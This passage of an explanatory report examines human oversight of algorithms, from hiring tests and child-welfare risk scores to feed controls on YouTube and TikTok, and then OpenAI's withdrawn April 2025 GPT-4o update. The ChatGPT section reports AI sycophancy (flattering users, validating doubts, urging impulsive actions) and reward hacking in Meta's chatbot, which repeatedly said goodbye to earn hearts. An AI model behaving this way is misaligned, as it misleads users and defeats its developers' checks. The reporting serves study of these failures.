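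Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If failing to investigate a child in danger is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a family, a person could reasonably override forecasts in ways that lower overall accuracy but prevent the worst errors.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for the same type of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and thinking ability. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Managers had this rating as well as the CV and interview, and could still hire whomever they wanted.

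The test contained useful information. Firms introduced it at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This matters because the median worker left after 99 days, and several weeks of that time were paid training.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. They calculated how many exceptions each of 445 managers made, as a share of the most they could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs. The average was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired workers who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, the workers hired by managers who made more exceptions should have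 stayed longer.

Other explanations are possible. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers included only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The firms also did not randomly assign managers different amounts of discretion, and some managers may have had applicants who were weaker in ways the data did not show.

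Comparing applicants from the same group deals with part of that problem. Some managers passed over a green or yellow applicant, hired a red one, and then hired the passed-over applicant in a later month. The green applicants hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red ones hired first, and the yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. For green applicants passed over in favour of yellow ones, the difference was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

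Among the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so there is no sign that they gained faster workers in return for shorter stays. Managers' exceptions in this job probably did more harm than good on average, though some individual exceptions may have been right.

### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a model has used county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It applies the label "mandatory" investigation to the reports with the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home. A worker can still decline to investigate these reports if a supervisor approves.

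After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had given the model wrong data, often by replacing a family's records with zeros. Deliberately showing call workers wrong scores would be unethical, so the fault provided a rare chance to study how workers respond to them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

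The workers often compensated when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

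They were less successful when the model overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, although the call itself may have justified some of the investigations into mislabelled reports.

The call workers' judgement can be checked against the later visits, without relying on the model. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had recognised many of the more serious cases.

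They may have done so without realising that the scores were wrong. A worker who hears an alarming call and reads a long family history will be inclined to investigate whatever the score. The study also looked back at past decisions, with no randomly assigned comparison group. Most of the scoring errors were small. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if workers were simply following the scores.

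### What the person knew

Both the managers and the call workers had information that the model lacked, but its value differed. The call workers could open the records that the fault had replaced with zeros and consider what the caller had said. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the records and this experience both probably helped, and they question whether workers trained with the tool from the start would do as well.

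The hiring managers had interviews and CVs, which may have told them little about how long someone would stay in a repetitive job. They also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. The participants in the forecasting experiments had even less to add, because they saw only the facts the model had already used.

Hoffman and colleagues' field study examined overrides of a test that was working normally, while De-Arteaga and colleagues' field study examined what happened when the scores were wrong. The second study did not establish whether call workers improved on correct scores. Overrides in the same office could therefore lower accuracy slightly when the system works and prevent serious errors when it fails.

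Some people are also much better at overriding than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, the evidence that some judges make better use of additional information is only suggestive, because the sample included just 62 judges.

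Courts and employers could give more freedom to people whose past overrides turned out well. They would need to record overrides and find out what happened afterwards, which is often difficult. For example, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court if released.

Limiting everyone's adjustments is simpler, and it improved accuracy in the third forecasting experiment. But the right limit depends on how wrong the model can be. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. If Allegheny County had allowed its call workers to move a score by only 2 points, they could not have corrected one that was 12 points too low.

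## Controls over social media feeds

People who adjusted a forecast could see the effect of their control, because the number they entered was the one used. When someone presses "Not interested" under a video, the next few videos would have differed from the last few anyway, so the person can't see what the button did.

### How a feed uses clicks and watch time

A social media feed is a stream of posts that a platform's software chooses and ranks for each user. The ranking draws on two kinds of signal. Explicit signals are actions users take to express a preference, such as following an account, liking a post or pressing "Not interested". Implicit signals come from other behaviour that the software records, such as how long a user watches a video.

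On older social networks, new users start by choosing friends or accounts to follow, and they can unfollow an account that bores them. TikTok relies much more on implicit signals. Its main screen, the For You page, plays one short video after another and adapts to what the user watches. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) quote TikTok's advice that the best way to shape this feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

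Implicit signals take no effort from the user, and every video produces one. But people also watch things they would rather not see. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video to the end, and the software will count that in favour of more betting videos. In July 2026, in preliminary findings against Meta over Instagram and Facebook, the European Commission said that features such as highly personalised recommendations shift the brain into "autopilot mode" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). If so, time spent watching is poor evidence of what a person wants.

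Behaviour can also change a feed substantially. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns which combination of liking, watching and skipping brings more of a chosen kind of video. On TikTok, it received twice as much negative mental-health content as a comparison account.

Users can rarely check whether a particular setting works. Platforms seldom document exactly what their controls do, many of the effects are vague or delayed, and random variation in the feed can hide them. Suppose cooking videos make up 30% of a feed and a button is meant to halve that share. In the next 20 videos, a user can expect three about cooking if the button works and six if it does nothing. But even if it does nothing, she has about a 24% chance of seeing four or fewer. To know what the button did, she would need to compare her feed with the one she would have had without pressing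 it.

### Satisfaction with sliders that did nothing

Users can't easily check whether a control works, so they might be pleased with one that doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The illusion of control*, using an experimental feed in a set of interviews and an online study. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. One control was a slider for the popularity of posts on a Twitter feed, and its placebo version showed posts at random.

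Users often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match what they had asked for, whether the controls worked or were random. This makes a broken control hard to discover through complaints. The researchers also asked about real platforms, where using the existing controls had little effect on satisfaction. People often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

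Vaccaro later joined a larger test of the same idea. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds and then rate how satisfied and in control they felt. Most participants had no strong stake in the feed, since they had only picked a few topics for it, such as sport or news. The researchers randomly assigned all the participants to five groups.

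| Group | People | Used the control | What the control did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control, newest posts first | 66 | – | – |
| No control, posts in random order | 66 | – | – |
| Working slider | 254 | 32% | Showed posts from one of seven levels of popularity |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 28% | Showed one of seven random portions of the feed |
| Swap button | 150 | 29% | Swapped the first two items |

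Satisfaction was nearly the same in all five groups. The largest estimated difference was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the working slider and the randomly ordered feed with no control. The researchers estimated a 96% probability that the true difference was below 0.45 points. In 2018, a placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point compared with no slider.

Low use explains part of the contrast. If a slider added a full point for each person who used it, and 28% used it, the group's average would rise by only 0.28. But the researchers also studied 123 regular Twitter users browsing their own feeds. About 64% of those offered the working slider used it, so the same effect would have raised the average by 0.64. The researchers estimated no average gain, with an upper limit of 0.43.

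Hsu and colleagues suggest another reason. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider showed people more posts, even if it picked them at random. In the newer experiment, people could scroll for the whole minute. The earlier slider may therefore have pleased people partly because it was useful, though not in the way its label described.

The five groups were designed to separate four explanations for a placebo effect:

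- People expect the slider to improve the feed, use it and then see the feed in a better light.
- People enjoy clicking on something and seeing a change.
- People like having a control available, even if they never use it.
- People prefer the variety of a shuffled feed.

Only the explanation based on expectations fit the results well. Neither the swap button, which gave people something to click, nor the shuffled feed made people noticeably more satisfied. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one. Those who used a slider felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

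This evidence for the role of expectations is indirect. The researchers did not ask participants what they expected, because asking could have changed their expectations. Participants also chose whether to use the slider. The researchers adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, such as how much control people generally feel they have over their lives, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

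Among the regular Twitter users, people who had a slider and did not use it reported more control than people without one, but they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think that these participants took "in control" to mean that they could have changed the feed, while those who moved the slider took it to mean that they had changed it. A questionnaire that mixes the two meanings measures perceived control poorly. It does not measure actual control at all, since the working slider's estimated effect on the feeling of control was no larger than the placebo's.

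Companies have released settings that did less than advertised. Facebook offered a "Friends Only" option for personal data but still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used, and later paid $5 billion in a settlement. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a placebo control could be justified in rare cases, such as when a user with an eating disorder asks for more dieting videos and the platform ignores the request. They argue that the user would endorse this to protect her health. She might, but the platform could protect her equally well by refusing the request openly.

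### Mozilla's test of four YouTube buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's controls change what people see. *Does this button work?* describes a randomised experiment among 22,722 volunteers who shared data on their recommendations through a browser extension. Volunteers rejected videos by clicking "Stop Recommending", and Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if YouTube later suggested a similar video. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the similarity.

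| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even YouTube's most effective button blocked less than half of the unwanted videos. In December 2021, one user removed a video from her watch history. Its title was about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week and what happened to her bones. For three months, YouTube kept recommending videos with nearly identical titles about people who ate gummy vitamins or drank a lava lamp, and it also recommended the grandmother video again.

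Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 participants and found that people felt the controls changed nothing at all, although each of YouTube's buttons had at least a small effect. The placebo sliders had the opposite result, giving people a slight sense of control that they didn't have. Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations* reports that some participants tried to avoid unwanted recommendations by watching videos while logged out, or through a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from.

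A YouTube spokeswoman told the New York Times that Mozilla's method did not take into account how YouTube's systems work, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She said the controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. YouTube said the tools act on a particular video or channel, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*.

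Mozilla's figures can reasonably be disputed as failure rates. If a user blocks one channel and YouTube recommends a similar video from another, Mozilla counts the recommendation as bad, even though the button has done what YouTube designed it to do. That doesn't help the user, because "Not interested" could refer to the video, the channel or the subject. A person who presses it under a video about swallowed lava lamps probably means more than that one video. Google, which owns YouTube, recommends in its design guidance that people be told what their feedback will do.

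The argument that filters create echo chambers is stronger for political opinions than for harmless subjects such as lava lamps. A platform could let people block harmless or distressing subjects but not viewpoints, though it would have to decide which category each request falls into.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Mozilla's figures are four years old and describe one platform. Kaplan and colleagues examined TikTok with automated accounts, which let them control everything the "user" did. Their main innovation was a way to copy an account's history. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok while one account watched and skipped videos, altered the data to appear to come from new accounts, and sent it again. To check the method, they looked at the next 200 videos queued for each account. Four clones had about as many cooking videos queued as the original, and far more than three new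 accounts without the copied history.

An ordinary user who presses a button cannot see what the feed would have shown otherwise. Cloned accounts make that comparison possible because they all start with the same history and the button is pressed on only one of them.

The researchers chose three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting) and ran the experiment five times for each, in three phases of 200 videos:

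1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching every video on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds.
2. Clones of this account expressed disinterest. Some skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked each one "Not Interested".
3. Half of the clones carried on in the same way. The other half started watching videos on the topic again.

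TikTok's feed adapted quickly in the first phase. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the 200 videos, and fitness reached 38%. For an account that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the videos and each of the other topics made up 1.5%.

A separate test measured the effect of disinterest most directly, by comparing cloned accounts with the same interest in cooking over their next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no history of interest in cooking.

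A person who is tired of cooking videos will usually skip them anyway, so the fairest measure of the button is the drop from 16% to 4.75%, a reduction of about 70%. At 4.75%, TikTok shows only nine or ten cooking videos in 200, so a user has to press the button only nine or ten times. But the user first has to find the button, which is in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that some users don't know it exists.

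The advantage was less consistent across the full experiment. In 10 of the 15 runs, the accounts that pressed "Not Interested" saw significantly fewer videos on the topic than those that skipped. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

In the third phase, the researchers counted an account as relapsed if, after it started watching the topic again, it received significantly more videos on that topic than a clone that was still expressing disinterest.

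| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Clicking "Not Interested" earlier therefore gave some but unreliable protection against topics returning when the accounts began to watch them again. The experiment doesn't show that the button's effect wears off with time, because the topics returned only after this change in behaviour. Betting may have returned less often because these accounts were shown so few betting videos to start watching.

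For cooking, a relapse arguably serves the user, since someone who watches recipes again has probably changed her mind. For betting, it could undo a decision that the user still stands by, because a few weak moments would count as renewed interest. The software can't use watch time to tell these situations apart. It could do so if a setting kept a topic out of the feed until the user changed that setting herself, whatever she watched in the meantime. TikTok offers keyword filters, but the researchers did not test them.

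"Not Interested" looks far more effective on TikTok than "Not interested" did on YouTube, but the two studies measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to one that a volunteer had rejected. The TikTok accounts rejected every video they came across on a topic, which few people would do, and the researchers measured the topic's share of the feed. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that their accounts never developed a new interest to replace the old one, as a person might, and that TikTok can change its software at any time. They accept that users who say the button does nothing may be describing their experience accurately, because a statistically significant drop can still be smaller than a user expected.

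The TikTok experiment is good evidence that a working control can change a feed in the direction its user intends. The accounts had no people behind them, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have enjoyed the changed feed more. Hsu and colleagues did ask people, but their working slider sorted posts by popularity for one minute, and few people may have wanted that change.

### A lasting choice of feed in the Netherlands

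A control can also work but not keep the user's choice. Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram could choose a feed without profiling, meaning one that does not use data about them to select posts. Until January 2026, both apps went back to the profiled feed when users closed them.

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. If users can choose between versions, that option must be directly and easily accessible. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, arguing that it was breaking these rules. The group asked for a fast preliminary ruling because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election.

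On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam largely agreed and gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users:

- Keep a user's choice of feed when she moves to another section of the platform, and when she closes the app or website and opens it again.
- Make the choice directly and easily accessible on the Facebook home page, in the Reels (short video) sections of both platforms, and on Instagram's home page in its Android app.

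A Dutch court found that Meta used a dark pattern, a design that undermines users' ability to choose freely, when it reset their chronological feed to the profiled one (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a chronological feed*). Meta's position implied that people who moved to another section had opted for the profiled feed again, which the court found implausible. The court also held that making people choose again every time they opened the app led to "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to ensure that Dutch users could set a chronological feed, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

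Meta appealed, saying that the work would take at least six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. It accepted that the changes affected the core of both systems and that a quicker temporary fix would be riskier. Dutch voters therefore did not get the lasting choice before the election, which had made the case urgent. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original ruling, but told the court that technical faults would delay them until mid-March for around 4% of users.

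By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the law and was mainly contesting the urgency and the deadline. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld both orders. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old limit after only 50 days.

Bits of Freedom lost on a smaller design point about Instagram's iPhone app, where users reach the other feed through a small downward arrow next to the words "For You". The group argued that this was not clear enough, but the court found it sufficiently plausible that people recognise the arrow as a menu symbol. A test in which a dozen users looked for the other feed would have been better evidence than either side's argument.

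Bits of Freedom had also complained that people who chose the feed without profiling got an interface that lacked some essential functions. The courts did not rule on this because the group had not requested an order on it. A user may therefore have a lasting choice between feeds and still lose functions by choosing the one without profiling.

Meta still denies breaking the law and has announced full proceedings on the question. Fabbri reports that Meta has also taken the preliminary case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), Bits of Freedom says that users in other European countries still lack the same choice.

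The orders settle whether Dutch users' choice lasts, but they don't settle how many people will make it or whether those people will prefer what they see. Fabbri himself asks how many will make it. The European Commission doesn't seem to know either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people switch to a feed without profiling or use other recommendation controls. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, about 70% of the people given a slider never used it, although they had only a minute to do so.

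## Thumbs-up ratings and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

A person who presses "Not interested" under a video is trying to change her own feed. When she rates a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the answer stays the same, but the company may use her rating to train the next version of the model for all its users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it had trained partly on such ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have.

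### From a button to a new model

OpenAI describes its use of ratings only in outline, but researchers at Meta have published a detailed account of theirs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people give to replies from Meta AI:

1. Users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. They do this for about one reply in 1,000.
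2. The researchers assembled a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the chance that a given reply would receive one. This estimate served as a reward signal, a score that the training software tries to raise.
3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt. Software picked the one with the highest score and adjusted the chatbot to make replies like it more likely. Training a model on scores in this way is called reinforcement learning. Two other reward signals, based on the judgements of expert annotators, covered helpfulness and safety.
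4. Meta gave the new versions to randomly chosen users and compared how many hearts each version received, a method known as an A/B test.

A company that likes the results can then release the new model to everyone.

As with the buttons on a feed, the user can't see what her rating did. It is one of a great many, so it has only a tiny influence on the new model, which arrives later. A written correction gives her control over the answer in front of her. If she types that the meeting is on Tuesday and not Monday, the chatbot writes a new answer, and she can check immediately whether it has the right day.

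People who rate answers also influence the answers that others get. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a chat on a warm note. Someone asking the same chatbot about a tax form may have different priorities.

### When approval outweighs quality

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her job and open a café. Answer A points out that her savings would last four months. It has a quality of 0.8 and a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up. Answer B praises her courage and barely mentions money. It has a quality of 0.6 and a 0.9 chance of a thumbs-up. The company scores each answer as its quality plus *w* times the chance of a thumbs-up, where *w* is the weight given to ratings:

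- Answer A scores 0.8 + 0.5*w*.
- Answer B scores 0.6 + 0.9*w*.

B scores higher than A when 0.4*w* is greater than 0.2, which means the weight *w* must be above 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.96, so training favours the warning about money. At 0.6, A scores 1.10 and B scores 1.14, so training favours the praise.

B can also win if the weight on ratings stays the same. If *w* stays at 0.4 but the company multiplies quality by 0.7 to make room for other goals, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.78. In practice the company doesn't know an answer's quality either, and has to estimate it with another reward signal.

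Meta's experiment shows the same trade-off in a real product. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed. These weights can't be compared directly with *w*, because the signals have different scales.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
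| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure. Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, presumably because people give hearts when they are leaving. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who were still talking.

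Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The gain is also small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The lower weight looks like a better compromise, and the researchers also preferred it.

### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave a fuller explanation on 2 May 2025.

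The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is like reducing the weight on quality in the café example while still counting ratings.

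OpenAI called this an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights or compare the model with a version trained without the new signal.

The checks before release gave mixed results:

- Offline tests, which run the model on prepared questions about subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.
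- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who chat with each model before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

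The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so the model should do well on this measure whether or not its answers had improved. Meta's method has the same weakness. Its reward model accurately predicted how many hearts different versions of the chatbot would get (a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions), but it seemed poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

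The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. According to the company, the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

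ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. They could write custom instructions asking for a different style of answer, but only OpenAI could withdraw the update. The company had not announced it in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users had little warning that ChatGPT's advice might have changed.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can block a release, even if the A/B tests look good.
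- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who have agreed to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first change matters most, because it allows testers' unease to outweigh good ratings. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several default personalities. Choosing a personality would give users a control whose effect they could see, but it would reduce sycophancy only if they chose the less flattering options.

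### Whether people prefer flattering answers

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a preprint in 2025. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

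In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

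Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined disputes and found larger effects on judgement. One varied whether participants thought an AI or a human had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is a serious problem for ratings, because a user who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has no reason to press thumbs-down.

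Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing model with a disapproving one. They did not include a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore exist because the disapproving model made people doubt themselves. The researchers also had no independent judgement of who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been correct to think they were.

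Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral model, using a second AI step to remove validating language from its answers. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with each of three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. If users are offered a menu of personalities, many may therefore choose a flattering chatbot.

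The evidence of harm was weaker when the sycophantic model was compared with a neutral one. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who talked to the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with others and were no more certain of their views. In another study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is some reason to think Cheng and colleagues partly measured the effect of disapproval, though the two teams asked different questions.

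More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model, each given different instructions about how readily to agree. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version scored lowest for satisfaction, at 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. But people did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users often.

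The ratings in that experiment did not reflect what people gained from the model. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with each version. In a separate task, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails, and an AI grader rated the final emails about equally good for both versions. Naveed and Fain varied tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed more than the disagreement itself. If so, a company could make an accurate model more popular by making it more tactful.

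### Feedback that helps a model improve

Users' feedback can improve answers considerably when it contains more than approval. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. Some users repeated or rephrased their request, some pointed out a mistake, with or without correcting it, and others asked for clarification. The researchers had AI models revise each answer with and without the user's comment. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

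The researchers used another AI model to judge whether each problem was fixed, and on these real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa of 0.24). They also ran a cleaner test, planting errors in good answers so that they knew the right correction. Agreement was much higher in this test (0.81), and feedback still raised the success rate, from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

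These figures are about repairing the answer that the user commented on. Using such comments to train a model for everyone is harder, because many apply only to the person who wrote them. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is right for that user, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. An AI filter classified only 48% of the comments as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

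Direct edits provide even more detail. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats them as a natural source of training data for writing and coding assistants, and reports better results from combining several types of feedback. A doctor who corrects an AI draft of a patient's notes sees the change immediately, and the company can later use the same edit for training. But the edit may draw on information the model didn't have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined notes from 30,000 patient visits and estimated that more than 45% of the notes edited by clinicians contained at least one change with no basis in the information given to the model. A doctor might, for example, add a new laboratory result. A model trained to reproduce such additions may learn to invent results.

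The researchers tested this on summaries of hospital stays, using edits simulated by an AI model because real ones are not public. Training on all the edits made the drafts more like those written by clinicians, but also added unsupported claims. When the researchers first removed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style, they kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported claims. Most of the researchers were affiliated with Abridge, which makes this kind of software, and they have not yet shown that the method works with real edits in a live product.

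This filtering is possible because an edit shows what the clinician changed. A company can't sort thumbs-up ratings this way because a rating doesn't record whether the user liked the facts or the compliment.

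## Doctors using a diagnostic aid that grows less accurate

A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic aid can leave a patient untreated. Having a doctor make the final decision protects patients only if the doctor notices such errors, even after the aid has worked well for months. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an aid for heart sounds that they made steadily less accurate.

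### An aid that went from 90% right to 0%

The researchers describe their 48 German-speaking participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who are qualified doctors working under supervision, and 11 were more experienced.

Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified each one as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and the screen showed two pictures of the sound. An AI aid also gave a one-word verdict. The researchers told participants that the aid had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the verdicts by hand to control how many were wrong.

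| Block of ten sounds | Right verdicts | False alarms | Missed abnormalities | Participants' accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 81.5%, below the aid's own accuracy |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Above the aid's, below that of people without it |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Above the aid's, below that of people without it |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 58.3%, above the aid's, below that of people without it |

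In the last block the sound and the pictures also came from different recordings, which gave participants a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the verdict before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and could revise their answer. Their first answers also showed how well people did without help.

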